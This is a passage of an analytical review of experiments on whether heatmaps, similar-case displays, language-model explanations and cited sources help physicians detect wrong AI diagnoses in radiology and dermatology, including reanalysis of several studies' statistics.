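A toy example has two feature maps of four cells each. The first responds to red dots on the retina. Its value is 4 in the top right cell and 0 elsewhere, and its weight for "moderate retinopathy" is 0.5. The second responds to healthy vessels. Its value is 2 in both top cells, and its weight is −0.25. The top right cell then gets 0.5 × 4 − 0.25 × 2 = 1.5. The top left cell gets −0.25 × 2 = −0.5, which is set to zero, so only the top right cell is coloured.

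The physician therefore sees only evidence in favour of the diagnosis. The healthy vessels in the top left lowered the score, but the heatmap leaves them blank, like an area that had no effect on the score. The heatmap is also coarse. Each of the seven cells across a 35 cm wide chest X-ray covers 5 cm, although networks that accept larger images produce finer grids. The strongest cell in every image usually gets the brightest colour, even when the evidence is weak. Unlike integrated gradients, Grad-CAM does not guarantee that its values add up to the change in the score.

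### Heatmaps compared with experts' outlines

In *Benchmarking saliency methods for chest X-ray interpretation*, Saporta, Gui and colleagues (2022) tested seven ways of making heatmaps, including Grad-CAM, on ten chest conditions. They compared the coloured areas with radiologists' outlines using intersection over union, which is the area that both shapes cover divided by the area that at least one of them covers. A heatmap can cover the whole abnormality and still score poorly if it also colours much of the surrounding area. For example, if a radiologist outlines 4 square centimetres and the heatmap colours those 4 plus another 6, the score is 4 ÷ 10, or 40%.

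Grad-CAM generally did best of the seven methods, but all of them matched the outlines significantly less well than a separate group of radiologists did. The heatmaps were worst for abnormalities that were small, had complex shapes or appeared in several places. Grad-CAM's heatmaps were more accurate when the model was more confident.

Retinopathy produces small, scattered abnormalities. In *Systematic Comparison of Heatmapping Techniques in Deep Learning* (2020), Van Craenendonck, Elen and colleagues combined three networks with ten heatmap methods and compared the results with retinal lesions that experts had marked pixel by pixel. On a scale from 0 to 1, the combinations scored between 0.21 and 0.51. Grad-CAM with the VGG16 network scored highest overall and did best on haemorrhages and hard exudates (yellowish deposits of fat). A pixel-level method did better on microaneurysms, which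 are much smaller. The most suitable heatmap for advanced disease may therefore show the earliest signs poorly.

A heatmap can score low on these tests because the method badly drew the part of the image the network used, even though it was the right part, or because the method correctly showed that the network used the wrong part. The second kind of heatmap could be the most useful one for a physician, since it reveals a prediction made for a bad reason, but she has no easy way to tell which kind she is looking at.

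A heatmap can be hard to use even when it is in roughly the right place. In *Algorithmic transparency and interpretability measures improve radiologists' performance in BI-RADS 4 classification* (2022), radiologists judged whether 200 suspicious breast lesions, about half of them malignant, were cancer. The heatmaps were brightest around the edge of the tumour, but the radiologists were used to examining the lesion itself. They found the heatmap unintuitive at first and rated it the least useful form of help, and on its own it did not improve their accuracy. A heatmap together with the model's certainty raised accuracy by 2.8%. Certainty also most influenced their willingness to change a diagnosis, so it probably accounts for much of the gain.

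### The cost of checking

Fok and Weld argue in *In Search of Verifiability* (2023) that an explanation improves decisions only to the extent that it lets a person verify the advice. If checking takes as much effort as doing the task alone, a busy person can sensibly either ignore the advice or accept it without checking, and the explanation changes neither option.

A check is worth making when

chance the advice is wrong × chance the check reveals it × cost of the mistake > cost of the check

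Suppose a radiologist takes 30 seconds to read a mammogram in full and 5 to look at one coloured spot. The model is wrong one time in ten, looking at the spot reveals half of those mistakes, and she would spend up to 200 seconds to avoid a mistake. Looking at the spot is worth 0.1 × 0.5 × 200 = 10 seconds of her time, more than the 5 it takes, so she looks. A full reading that caught every mistake would be worth 20 seconds, less than the 30 it takes. She is supposed to do the full reading regardless, but the calculation shows why she might be tempted to skip it on a busy day.

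Vasconcelos, Jörke and colleagues tested this idea in *Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making* (2023). In five experiments, 731 participants solved mazes with help from a simulated AI system. Explanations reduced over-reliance when the maze was hard and the explanation made the answer easy to check, but not when the maze was easy enough to solve directly. People can check a highlighted route through a maze by tracing it, but a physician shown a coloured patch on a lung still has to decide whether the shadow under it is pneumonia, which is the hard part of the task.

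If the argument is right, a heatmap should also help physicians catch false positives more than false negatives. It shows them where to look when the model wrongly reports a cancer. To check a negative result, they still have to search the whole image, as they would without the model. The experienced readers in the Nottingham study easily dismissed false marks but missed many of the cancers that were not marked. Adding a heatmap to a negative result would do little to help them, and could even discourage them from searching the uncoloured regions.

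### The Milan study, where heatmaps halved the errors

*Evaluating Cognitive Biases in AI-Assisted Mammography Interpretation* (Pesapane, Latronico and colleagues, 2026) reports the strongest result in favour of heatmaps. Between March and June 2024, six breast radiologists at a cancer centre in Milan each read 200 mammograms, half of which showed cancer. They read them unaided, with AI advice, and with AI advice plus a Grad-CAM heatmap, with at least a month between sessions. According to AuntMinnieEurope, the researchers secretly shifted 30% of the AI's recommendations by one BI-RADS category, "enough to be plausible, not enough to be obviously wrong".

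That gave 60 altered examinations, or 360 readings per condition. In half of them, the radiologist saw the advice first (AI-first), and in the other half she gave her own answer before seeing it (reader-first).

| Wrong advice followed | Without heatmap | With heatmap |
|---|---|---|
| AI-first | 65 of 180 (36.1%) | 32 of 180 (17.8%) |
| Reader-first, correct answer revised | 61 of 180 (33.9%) | 31 of 180 (17.2%) |

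The two rows measure slightly different things. A radiologist who sees the advice first may choose the altered category because she would have chosen it anyway, which can easily happen when it is only one step off. If that explains 10% of readings in both conditions, the wrong advice accounted for about 26% without heatmaps and 8% with them, making the heatmaps look even more effective. The reader-first figures avoid this problem because they count only correct first answers that became wrong. But their denominator of 180 seems to include first answers that were already wrong. Unaided, the radiologists were right on 86.2% of the unaltered examinations. If their first answers here were about as accurate, about 155 of the 180 could have changed for the worse, and the over-reliance rate would be about 39% without heatmaps and 20% with them.

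The least experienced radiologists improved the most, with their AI-first rate falling from 41.7% without heatmaps to 20.0% with them. But each experience group had only two people, and without heatmaps the least and most experienced groups differed by just 7 readings out of 60 (41.7% against 30.0%).

The order of the sessions is a serious concern. AuntMinnieEurope describes the three conditions as "sequential", with heatmaps last, and mentions no randomisation. If all the radiologists followed that order, they first saw the heatmaps on their third reading of the same 200 mammograms. By then they had more practice with the images and the AI's advice, and that practice alone may have made them less influenced by a wrong category. The drop was almost the same in the AI-first and reader-first readings, so either the heatmaps or practice could explain it. A group that received AI advice without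 heatmaps in both the second and third sessions would have shown how much of the drop was due to practice.

The published odds ratio implies a smaller effect of heatmaps than the raw counts do. An odds ratio compares the odds of following wrong advice in the two conditions. In the AI-first counts, the odds are 65 ÷ 115 = 0.57 without heatmaps and 32 ÷ 148 = 0.22 with them, a ratio of about 0.38. The published ratio, adjusted with a statistical model that allows for repeated readings by the same people, is 0.56. Starting from 36.1%, a ratio of 0.56 would mean a fall to about 24%, a reduction of about a third rather than the half in the raw counts.

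The adjustment moved the ratio closer to 1, whereas adjustments of this kind usually move it further away, because pooling cautious and trusting readers hides part of the effect on each. The published confidence interval (0.44 to 0.71) is also narrower than expected from the counts. A simple calculation from the 360 AI-first readings gives about 0.23 to 0.62, and an interval as narrow as the published one would ordinarily require about four times as many readings. One possible explanation for both differences is that the researchers fitted the model to more readings than the altered ones, which would dilute the effect and narrow the interval. Comparing the same reader on the same mammogram could also narrow it. AuntMinnieEurope gives no reason for the difference. Both intervals exclude 1, so chance is unlikely to explain the whole drop, but neither accounts for an effect of session order.

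### Clinicians given a deliberately biased model

In *Measuring the Impact of AI in the Diagnosis of Hospitalized Patients* (2023), Jabbour and colleagues avoided the order problem by randomly assigning each of 457 hospital clinicians to see AI predictions either with or without heatmaps. The clinicians, who included physicians, nurse practitioners and physician assistants, diagnosed the cause of acute respiratory failure in written cases with chest X-rays. Their options were pneumonia, heart failure and chronic obstructive pulmonary disease.

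Some predictions came from a reasonably accurate model and others from deliberately biased models. One of the biased models favoured pneumonia whenever the patient was 80 or older. The biased models' heatmaps highlighted parts of the X-ray that were irrelevant to the diagnosis, so an attentive clinician could notice that something was wrong.

| Change from unaided accuracy of 73.0% | Prediction-only | Prediction plus heatmap |
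|---|---|---|
| Standard model | +2.9 points | +4.4 points |
| Biased model | −11.3 points | −9.1 points |

With the biased model, heatmaps recovered about 2.3 points of accuracy (95% confidence interval −2.7 to 7.2), so a useful effect remains possible. At the upper end of that range, heatmaps would have reversed almost two thirds of the accuracy loss the model caused, but clinicians would still have done worse than with no AI.

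Heatmaps should have helped here, because they showed that the model was relying on the wrong thing. Two thirds of the clinicians didn't know that AI models could be systematically biased, so they may not have known what a misplaced patch of colour meant. The benchmark results suggest another reason. Heatmaps for correct predictions often spill over into healthy tissue or fall slightly to one side, and a clinician who gets used to ignoring this will also ignore colour that is misplaced because the model is wrong.

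### Highlighted areas and similar cases

A heatmap is a local explanation because it concerns the image on the screen. A global explanation describes how the system works in general, for instance by showing similar images from earlier cases. *Care to Explain?* (Prinster, Mahmood and colleagues, 2024) compared the two with 220 radiologists and other physicians. Each physician saw chest X-rays with the patient's history and a diagnosis from a supposed AI system. Some of the diagnoses were wrong. A panel of radiologists chose the cases to resemble real practice, according to Applied Radiology's *Study Says Incorrect AI Advice Influences Diagnostic Decisions*.

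| Physicians' accuracy | Local explanation | Global explanation |
|---|---|---|
| AI right | 92.8% | 85.3% |
| AI wrong | 23.6% | 26.1% |

Physicians erred on about three quarters of the cases where the advice was wrong, whichever type of explanation they received. The experiment compared the two types with each other, but no physicians received the advice without an explanation or worked unaided, so the results cannot show whether explanations reduced over-reliance, increased it or made no difference.

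In that comparison, local explanations, which highlight part of the image, made physicians 7.5 points more accurate than global explanations did when the AI was right, and perhaps 2.5 points less accurate when it was wrong. We'd expect this pattern if highlighting simply makes the advice more persuasive. Highlighting may still be the better display, because on these estimates it gives higher average accuracy unless the AI is wrong in at least three-quarters of cases. A hospital that looked only at average accuracy would therefore choose it, even though it wouldn't help physicians catch the AI's mistakes.

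### Experiments in which the marked advice was right

In *Non-task expert physicians benefit from correct explainable AI advice when reviewing X-rays* (2023), Gaube, Suresh and colleagues gave 222 physicians only accurate advice. Each case included a chest X-ray, a short history and a suggested diagnosis, and some X-rays had an annotation marking where the condition was visible. The analysis used six of the eight cases, excluding a normal X-ray with nothing to mark and an X-ray that had lost its annotation to a technical fault.

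Annotations raised the accuracy of physicians in internal and emergency medicine by 5.7 percentage points (p = 0.042). Radiologists improved by 3.4 points, which was not statistically significant (p = 0.12), though the annotation also seemed to help them substantially on the hardest case. The other physicians did about as well as the radiologists when the advice was annotated. Annotations barely changed either group's confidence.

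Because every suggestion was right, a physician who copied all of them without looking at the X-ray would have scored 100%. The annotations may have helped physicians see the disease for themselves, or they may only have made the advice more convincing, in which case they would do harm when the advice was wrong. The experiment cannot distinguish these explanations or detect over-reliance. It does show that annotations can reduce under-reliance, since the physicians without them rejected or overlooked more correct advice.

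That benefit can be large. In *Underreliance Harms Human-AI Collaboration More Than Overreliance in Medical Imaging*, 125 participants looked for bleeding inside the skull in three sessions: without AI, with a prediction, and with a prediction plus annotations. Rejecting right advice hurt their performance more than following wrong advice did, and annotations reduced how much they rejected right advice. Which error does more damage depends on the model's accuracy. If a model is right on 85 of 100 yes-or-no cases, a reader who rejects one in five of its right answers makes 17 mistakes, while accepting all its wrong answers adds only 15. With a less accurate model, accepting wrong answers would do more damage.

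### A heatmap with no diagnosis attached

In the 2021 experiment by Rainey and colleagues, radiographers and students answered before seeing a heatmap, after seeing it, and again after seeing the AI's diagnosis. This order lets readers examine the effect of a heatmap without a prediction, although every change after the heatmap also includes the effect of looking at the image a second time.

Heatmaps left overall accuracy almost unchanged, at 52.2% before and 52.8% after. But on X-rays that showed an injury or other abnormality, accuracy fell from 62.7% to 58.5%, then rose to 70.3% once participants saw the diagnosis. The paper's text gives a larger fall for the same comparison, from 65.9% to 57.6% (p = 0.015), without explaining the difference. Students' accuracy fell most, from 63.3% to 50.7%, while qualified radiographers' accuracy fell from 68.4% to 64.5%. Only nine of the 21 examinations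 showed an abnormality, so one or two confusing heatmaps could account for much of the decline.

A heatmap without a diagnosis shows which parts of the X-ray influenced the model but not whether the model classified the bone as normal. A student who has found a fracture and then sees the colour somewhere else may conclude that the fracture is not real. That would also fit the results for the examinations that the AI got wrong, where accuracy fell from 62.3% to 58.8% after the heatmap and by only about another point after the wrong diagnosis.

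The students also reported more often that the heatmap had changed their minds, in 23.5% of responses compared with 14.3% for qualified radiographers. Both groups trusted the AI less by the end. Their average ratings fell by 0.7 on a scale from 0 to 5, which is reasonable given that the classifier was right on only 12 examinations.

### Why the results differ

| Study | Readers | Comparison | Result when the AI was wrong |
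|---|---|---|---|
| Pesapane and colleagues | 6 breast radiologists | Prediction without and with heatmap | Followed in 36.1% and 17.8% of AI-first readings |
| Jabbour and colleagues | 457 hospital clinicians | Prediction without and with heatmap | Accuracy of about 61.7% and 63.9% |
| Prinster and colleagues | 220 physicians | Highlighted area and similar cases | Accuracy of 23.6% and 26.1% |
| Rainey and colleagues | 94 radiographers and students | Before and after heatmap, no diagnosis yet | Accuracy of 62.3% and 58.8% |

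Only the Milan study found clear protection, and the way it created the wrong advice may partly explain why. It changed the AI's recommendation after the model had produced it. If the heatmap was left unchanged, it still reflected the model's original and usually better prediction. A radiologist might then notice that a high-risk category did not fit the faint, scattered colour beside it, or that a low-risk one did not fit a bright lesion. A real model error produces no such mismatch, because the prediction and the heatmap come from the same faulty calculation. For example, when a network mistakes a harmless fold of tissue for a tumour, Grad-CAM highlights the fold.

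The size of the Milan effect is also a little surprising given what the heatmaps show. A BI-RADS category rates how suspicious a mammogram looks overall, while a heatmap mainly shows where the model's evidence came from, which doesn't settle whether a lesion belongs in category 3 or 4. The colour may simply have prompted the radiologists to look at the lesion again and use their own judgement, in which case a plain reminder could work as well and would be cheaper.

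*The impact of AI suggestions on radiologists’ decisions* (2023), another mammography experiment that planted wrong suggestions, found no comparable protection. Its 92 radiologists read mammograms with suggestions, and some could also consult heatmaps and lists of the image features behind each suggestion. They tended to follow both right and wrong suggestions, whatever explanation they had. A senior radiologist had drawn the heatmaps by hand over the area most likely to look diseased, so they looked plausible and gave little sign that a suggestion was wrong. The heatmaps also stayed hidden until the reader clicked a button. Readers inclined to accept a suggestion have no reason to click, so the heatmaps may not reach the people they are meant to help.

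Differences between readers are harder to assess. The least experienced of the Milan radiologists benefited most, and Gaube's radiologists gained less from annotations than the other physicians did. But breast radiologists may get more from a heatmap than a hospital physician who reads chest X-rays only occasionally, because they know what a suspicious lesion looks like. Zewe's *The benefits of medical AI assistance vary based on user expertise* describes a dermatology experiment in which the effect of an explanation also depended on how much the user already knew.

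Specialists don't always benefit from a heatmap, either. Guo, Hamarneh and colleagues asked 35 neurosurgeons to grade brain tumours on 25 MRI scans each. Their accuracy was 82.5% unaided, 87.7% with the model's prediction and 88.5% when they also saw a heatmap. The model alone was 88.0% accurate. As in the retinal studies, nearly all of the improvement came with the prediction, and the extra 0.8 points with the heatmap were not statistically significant. With the model's help, the neurosurgeons were about as accurate as the model itself, like the general ophthalmologists in the Google study, so they too may have been copying it.

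The measured effect of a heatmap also depends on what it is compared with. In *Fool Me Once?* (2024), 85 healthcare practitioners relied too much on AI advice about chest X-rays when it came with a written explanation, and less so when a heatmap accompanied the text. The heatmap's apparent protective effect is therefore relative to a level of over-reliance that the written explanation had raised.

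The difference in results seems to come more from the experiments' design than from their readers. Jabbour's experiment was much larger than the Milan one, assigned heatmaps at random, and used heatmaps that showed visible signs of the model's faults. It found at most a modest benefit. I expect the Milan effect to shrink in a repeat that randomises the order of sessions and uses the model's own mistakes.

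 A different display might do better than either study's heatmaps, if it gave physicians something they could check.

*2-Factor Retrieval for Improved Human-AI Decision Making in Radiology* (2024) tests a display that lets clinicians check the AI's suggested diagnosis against other chest X-rays. The software retrieves X-rays labelled with that diagnosis and shows them unprocessed beside the patient's. If the AI suggests a collapsed lung and the patient's X-ray looks nothing like the retrieved examples, the clinician has a reason to doubt the suggestion without having to interpret a heatmap. Clinicians' accuracy rose with this display, particularly among radiologists who had low confidence in their decisions. However, the physicians in Prinster's study also saw similar cases, and they still answered incorrectly in most of the cases where the AI's advice was wrong. The relevant test of over-reliance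 is how often clinicians reject a wrong diagnosis when the retrieved images make it look plausible.

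## Experiments with explanations written by language models

A heatmap shows a physician where to look but not why the coloured area matters. A language model can give the reason in clinical terms, for instance that a mole is probably a melanoma because its border is irregular and its colour uneven. The physician can then look for those signs herself. The risk is that the model can write an equally fluent explanation for a wrong diagnosis.

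A written explanation may come from a second model that had no part in the diagnosis, whereas a heatmap is computed from the diagnosing network itself. In *Explainable AI as a Double-Edged Sword in Dermatology*, Xu, Hu and colleagues (2025) used image classifiers to diagnose photographs of skin and passed each diagnosis to GPT-4V, an OpenAI language model that can read images. They told GPT-4V that the photograph "is diagnosed as" the classifier's label and asked for the reasons, without giving it the option to disagree. When the classifier mislabeled an irregular but benign mole as a melanoma, GPT-4V justified the label by pointing out that one half of the mole didn't match the other.

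Explanations like these should hardly change a reader's mind, because they sound convincing whether the diagnosis is right or wrong. Suppose the AI is right in 10 cases out of 12 (odds of 5 to 1), and the explanation is convincing for 90% of its right predictions and 80% of its wrong ones. A convincing explanation then multiplies the odds by 90 ÷ 80, to about 5.6 to 1, which raises the chance that the AI is right from 83% to 85%.

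### Lay people judging moles

In the first of Xu's two experiments, run in spring 2024, each of 623 people without medical training looked at 12 photographs of moles and decided whether each mole was a melanoma or benign. The classifier was right on ten photographs and wrong on two. Each person was randomly assigned one of four displays. One showed only the classifier's prediction and confidence, and the other three added either a Grad-CAM heatmap, three similar images, or text written by GPT-4V.

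These results come from the December 2025 preprint. The final article appeared in Nature Medicine on 4 August 2026 under a different title, according to *The Persuasively Misinformed Patient*, a summary from the lead author's department, Columbia DBMI. The figures for text and for the prediction alone match those reported from the published article in Digital Health Insights' *When AI explains itself, does it help or hurt clinical decision-making?* (2026).

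| Change in lay people's accuracy (points) | AI right | AI wrong | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prediction-only | +8.6 | −14.6 | +4.8 |
| Prediction plus heatmap | +9.5 | −15.3 | +5.5 |
| Prediction plus similar images | +10.9 | −17.0 | +6.3 |
| Prediction plus text | +13.4 | −21.1 | +7.7 |

The displays that improved accuracy most when the AI was right also reduced it most when the AI was wrong. Compared with the prediction alone, text explanations increased both the gain and the loss by about half. Like the highlighting in Prinster's study, the text seems mainly to have made the advice more persuasive. By these figures, the prediction alone stops improving average accuracy when the AI is wrong in 37% of cases, and adding text raises that threshold only to 39%.

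Text still gave the highest average accuracy, and by the same arithmetic it would beat the prediction alone unless the AI was wrong in more than about 42% of cases. Across all four displays, nearly all of the improvement came from fewer false alarms on benign moles, where accuracy rose by about 11 points. Accuracy on melanomas rose by half a point, which could easily be chance.

The statistical evidence against text explanations is weaker than it appears from the table. Compared with the prediction alone, text did not significantly increase accuracy when the AI was right (p = 0.18) or significantly reduce it when the AI was wrong (p = 0.11). However, the accuracy gap between the two situations was 11.3 points wider with text, a significant difference (p = 0.03) with a plausible range of 1 to 22 points.

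Three dermatologists also rated each explanation for correctness and for how well it supported the diagnosis. When the AI was right, poor text explanations raised accuracy by roughly 9 to 12 points more than poor heatmaps or poorly matched images did. People seem to have responded to being given reasons, whether or not the reasons were good. When the AI was wrong, text explanations weakened the link between people's confidence and their accuracy.

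Xu and colleagues called people "deferential" if they were wrong on every image the AI got wrong. Unaided, these people had been right 65.8% of the time, compared with 72.5% for the rest. Xu concludes that those who most need help are the easiest to mislead. But each person saw only two wrong predictions, as with Gaube's "susceptible" physicians, and someone who is bad at judging moles is more likely to get both images wrong whatever the AI suggests.

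### Primary care physicians and a harder task

The second experiment, in summer 2024, gave 153 primary care physicians the harder task of typing up to three possible diagnoses for each photograph, in order of likelihood. The main analysis covered images of four conditions: atopic dermatitis, pityriasis rosea, Lyme disease and cutaneous T-cell lymphoma. The AI was right on 80% of those images.

Without the AI, the physicians put the right diagnosis first 11.5% of the time and included it among their three diagnoses 16.1% of the time. The AI raised these figures to about 33% and 60%. The rate of putting the right diagnosis first rose by 25.8 points with the prediction alone and 17.7 points with a text explanation. On average, clinicians did best with the prediction alone, as Zewe reports, but the 8.1-point difference was not significant (p = 0.27). The data are compatible with anything from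 a 21-point disadvantage for the text to a 4-point advantage.

Wrong predictions changed the physicians' accuracy by at most about 2 percentage points with any display. Xu and colleagues take this as evidence that physicians resist the AI's errors, but accuracy couldn't have fallen far because it started at 11.5%. A physician who mistakes a Lyme rash for ringworm and then switches to the AI's wrong suggestion of pityriasis rosea has copied the AI's mistake without lowering her score, since both answers are wrong. A better test would count how often physicians adopted the AI's wrong diagnosis, whatever they had written first.

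The physicians also often didn't use the AI's correct advice. Even if every aided success came on an image the AI got right, they ranked its correct diagnosis first in at most 41% of those cases and included it among their three in at most about 75%. Many probably ranked their own diagnosis first and listed the AI's below it. That is prudent if the AI is often wrong, but here it was right four times out of five, so some of their apparent resistance to its errors was under-reliance.

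A comparison with 320 medical students on the same task better supports the idea that experience protects against automation bias. The students relied on the AI more than the physicians did, whether it was right or wrong. After adjustment for other differences, the share of deferential participants was 6.7 percentage points higher among students than physicians (p = 0.04).

Xu told Zewe that clinicians already have a diagnosis in mind and check the AI against their training, while lay people use the explanation to form an opinion. This is probably truer of dermatologists than of these physicians, whose own first choice was wrong nearly nine times in ten. Text explanations did have one benefit for these physicians, whose confidence correlated more strongly with their accuracy when they had text (0.49) than when they had no AI (0.08). This could help a physician decide which patients to refer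 to a dermatologist.

### When the AI answers first

In both experiments, Xu and colleagues randomly assigned people to the AI-first or the reader-first order and had everyone answer twice. AI-first participants gave their second answer after the AI's output had disappeared from the screen. Everyone had seen the same information by the second answer, and its accuracy hardly depended on the order. The two orders differed by half a point among lay people and 2 points among physicians, and neither difference was significant.

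The case against showing the AI's answer first is based on the share of deferential participants. Among lay people, showing it first raised that share by an average of 8.4 points, which was not significant after adjustment. The largest increase among physicians, which Xu described to Columbia DBMI as "particularly strong deference", was 19 points, in those who received text. With 153 physicians split between eight groups, or about 19 in each, that increase amounts to only three or four people.

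This experiment is weak evidence that clinicians should commit to a diagnosis before seeing the AI's, although Xu and colleagues call it clear evidence. Their advice may be right, but the two groups also gave their final answers under different conditions, because only the reader-first group could still see the AI's output.

### Step-by-step reasoning for radiologists

Written explanations look considerably better in *The effect of medical explanations from large language models on diagnostic accuracy* (Spitzer, Hendriks and colleagues, 2026), an experiment with 101 American radiologists. Each radiologist diagnosed the same 20 cases from the New England Journal of Medicine's Image Challenge, giving 2,020 assessments. Each case combined a short clinical description with CT or MRI images, and the radiologists typed their diagnoses.

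Radiologists worked either without AI or with advice from GPT-4 in one of three formats, assigned at random. "Standard output" gave a diagnosis with little or no reasoning. A second format ranked five possible diagnoses and commented on each. The third explained step by step how the findings led to a single diagnosis. The ranges in the table show how the rate varied with whether the explanation itself was correct.

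| | GPT-4's own accuracy | Radiologists' gain over no AI | Right advice followed | Wrong advice followed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard output | 75% | +5.0 points | 81–90% | 25–31% |
| Ranked list (first diagnosis) | 65% | +2.5 points | 75–88% | 63–80% |
| Step-by-step | 80% | +12.2 points | 91–94% | 30% |

Only the step-by-step group did significantly better than the radiologists without AI. It also scored 7.2 points higher than the group given standard output (plausible range 0.3 to 14.2). Spitzer and colleagues conclude that seeing the model's reasoning helps physicians identify and correct its errors.

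The results don't fit the idea that radiologists used the model's step-by-step reasoning to check its diagnoses. They overrode wrong diagnoses about 70% of the time with step-by-step reasoning and 69 to 75% of the time with standard output, so the reasoning didn't help them reject more mistakes than a bare answer did. They also followed right diagnoses slightly more often when the step-by-step explanation contained errors (94.0%) than when it was correct (90.8%). If they had been using the reasoning as a check, the errors should have made them hesitate more.

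Radiologists who overrode GPT-4's mistakes didn't always correct them. Spitzer and colleagues note that GPT-4 alone outperformed every group of radiologists, so the step-by-step group must have scored below GPT-4's 80% overall. These radiologists agreed with more than 90% of GPT-4's correct diagnoses, so they were right on at most about 37% of the cases it got wrong. They therefore rejected GPT-4's wrong diagnosis and gave another wrong one in at least a third of those cases.

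Part of the 7.2-point lead came from better advice, because asking GPT-4 to reason step by step also changed its diagnoses. For a patient whose tumour began in the eye and spread to the liver, the step-by-step output correctly gave melanoma of the eye, while the ranked list put metastatic carcinoma first and didn't mention melanoma. Across the 20 cases, step-by-step reasoning gave 16 correct diagnoses and standard output gave 15.

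If radiologists are right 90% of the time when the advice is right and 30% when it is wrong, correct advice on one more of the 20 cases would raise their average accuracy by 3 points. That would explain less than half of the step-by-step group's lead. This group may also have been slightly better to begin with, since each group had only about 25 radiologists and nobody recorded how well they diagnosed these cases unaided.

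Spitzer and colleagues adjusted the comparison in several ways, with mixed results. After they accounted for whether GPT-4's diagnosis and explanation were right, the step-by-step group still did significantly better than the standard-output group, with an odds ratio of about 1.7. On the cases where all three formats were equally right or equally wrong, step-by-step explanations had no significant advantage. This second comparison is fairer but uses fewer cases.

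The lead fell to 2.5 points after adjustment for decision time, the length of GPT-4's output and the length of the radiologists' answers. That adjustment is probably too strict, because reading a longer argument is part of how an explanation would work, and step-by-step explanations averaged 189 words, compared with 63 for standard output.

After another adjustment, for the radiologists' experience and skills, the step-by-step group's lead over standard output was reportedly 7.0 points and no longer significant (p = 0.08). However, the paper gives the same figures for standard output against no AI. Subtracting that 7.0 from the step-by-step group's adjusted gain of 15.1 points gives a lead of 8.1 over standard output, so the reported weakening may be a misprint.

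The ranked list did badly even though many physicians are trained to consider several diagnoses. Radiologists accepted its first choice in most cases where that choice was wrong. Spitzer and colleagues suggest that a list of five looks complete and discourages people from thinking of a sixth. Differences between the cases may also explain part of the result, since the list's first choice was wrong on seven and the step-by-step answer on only four.

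### Text and heatmaps on the same X-rays

*Fool Me Once?* (2024) is the most direct comparison of text explanations with heatmaps among people with medical training. Its 85 participants were doctors and medical students who had learned to read chest X-rays but were not radiologists. Each judged 80 cases: 20 with the AI's finding alone, 20 with a Grad-CAM heatmap, 20 with text and 20 with both. The order was random, and the AI was right 70% of the time. A small model trained on sentences from radiology reports wrote the text, so the explanations had the style of a colleague's report.

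Averaged over all cases, accuracy was similar whether participants saw no explanation, text, a heatmap, or both text and a heatmap. When the AI was wrong, accuracy with text alone was 6.2 points lower than with a heatmap alone and 7.3 points lower than with both. Text did the most harm when it described the X-ray mostly accurately but supported a wrong finding. Participants were then about 10% more likely to agree with the AI than when they had no explanation, which suggests that true statements about an image can make a false conclusion more believable.

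Text also reduced under-reliance. When the AI was right but its explanation contained many errors, participants did about 6 points better with text than with either display that included a heatmap. Like the lay people in Xu's study, they were more easily persuaded by poor text than by a poor heatmap.

Three radiologists had rated the correctness of every explanation. The combination of text and heatmap did best when the explanation's quality matched the correctness of the AI's answer, with a good explanation for a right finding or a poor one for a wrong finding. In those cases, accuracy was 6.3 points higher than with no explanation. However, physicians can't choose to see only such cases, and over all cases the combination had no significant advantage.

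The participants' preferences were a poor guide to safety. On average, they ranked text explanations first and heatmaps last. They also thought the AI that came with heatmaps was 17% less accurate than the one that came with text, although the same classifier made both sets of predictions. Participants also took longer with text, at 43 seconds per case compared with 36 without an explanation.

Explanations that name a sign and show where it is might help specialists more. In the 2025 eye-tracking study *Dermatologist-like explainable AI enhances melanoma diagnosis accuracy*, 76 dermatologists reached a balanced accuracy (the average of sensitivity and specificity) of 79.9% with AI support alone and 82.7% with added explanations. These averages don't show whether the explanations helped when the AI was wrong.

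### Citations that seem to support the answer

A citation should be easier to check than a model's own account of its reasons, because a physician can compare the answer with the source. In the August 2026 study by Chanda and colleagues, physicians rated whether each cited passage supported the system's answer before deciding whether to change their own.

| Response to advice | At least one citation judged supportive | No citation judged supportive |
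|---|---|---|
| Switched from a wrong answer to right advice | 93 of 121 (76.9%) | 17 of 50 (34.0%) |
| Gave up a right answer after wrong advice | 15 of 23 (65.2%) | 2 of 25 (8.0%) |

Over-reliance was about eight times as common when a citation seemed to support the wrong answer. There were only 23 such decisions, so the true rate could be anywhere from about 47% to 83%, but even 47% is far above the 8% rate for other decisions.

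The physicians had good reason to pay attention to citations, because apparent support was a useful sign of whether the system was right. Three physicians rated the sources for 192 questions. The system was right on 143 of the 154 questions where the majority saw support for its answer, and on 25 of the 38 where the majority didn't. By the same calculation as for convincing text, apparent support nearly doubles the odds that the answer is right, and its absence cuts them by almost three quarters, which is the larger change. Of the system's 24 wrong answers, 11 seemed to have support.

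Some of those passages may have been about the right disease or drug but lacked the fact that settled the question. Chanda and colleagues argue that such a citation can be more dangerous than none, because it makes the answer look checked. Their experiment can't prove this, because every answer came with citations. The physicians also rated the sources after seeing the system's answer. A physician who had already begun to doubt her own choice might have rated the sources more generously as a result. Her change of mind would then have affected the rating, rather than the reverse.

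Under-reliance on the system reduced these physicians' accuracy more than over-reliance did. In 219 decisions, either the physician's first answer or the system's was right, but not both. The physicians' final answer was right in 141 of these, but they would have been right in 171 if they had always taken the system's answer. In the 75 of these decisions where no citation seemed supportive, the system was right 50 times, yet physicians usually kept their own answer. A hospital that responded only by warning physicians about misleading citations could lower their average accuracy.

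The physicians probably read the sources more carefully than they would in a clinic. They had to rate every passage before continuing, and the software highlighted the relevant sentences and hid the names of the guidelines and textbooks. A physician who sees a respected guideline's name and doesn't have to open it might trust the citation without reading it.

### Why the results differ, and how old the models are

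The results differ partly because some readers could check more for themselves than others. Most lay people can't tell whether a slightly uneven border is a sign of melanoma, so they rely on the text for both the evidence and its interpretation. Spitzer's radiologists could compare each step with a written case history and images of a kind they read every day. That should make written reasons safer for them, but they rejected wrong advice no more often with the reasons than without.

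The experiments also differed in what the model had to explain. GPT-4V had to justify another model's label, while GPT-4 and Chanda's system gave reasons or sources for their own answers. Reasoning before answering can make a model's diagnosis more accurate, so physicians may do better without becoming better at judging advice. To separate these effects, researchers would need to show the same diagnosis to some physicians with the reasoning and to others without it.

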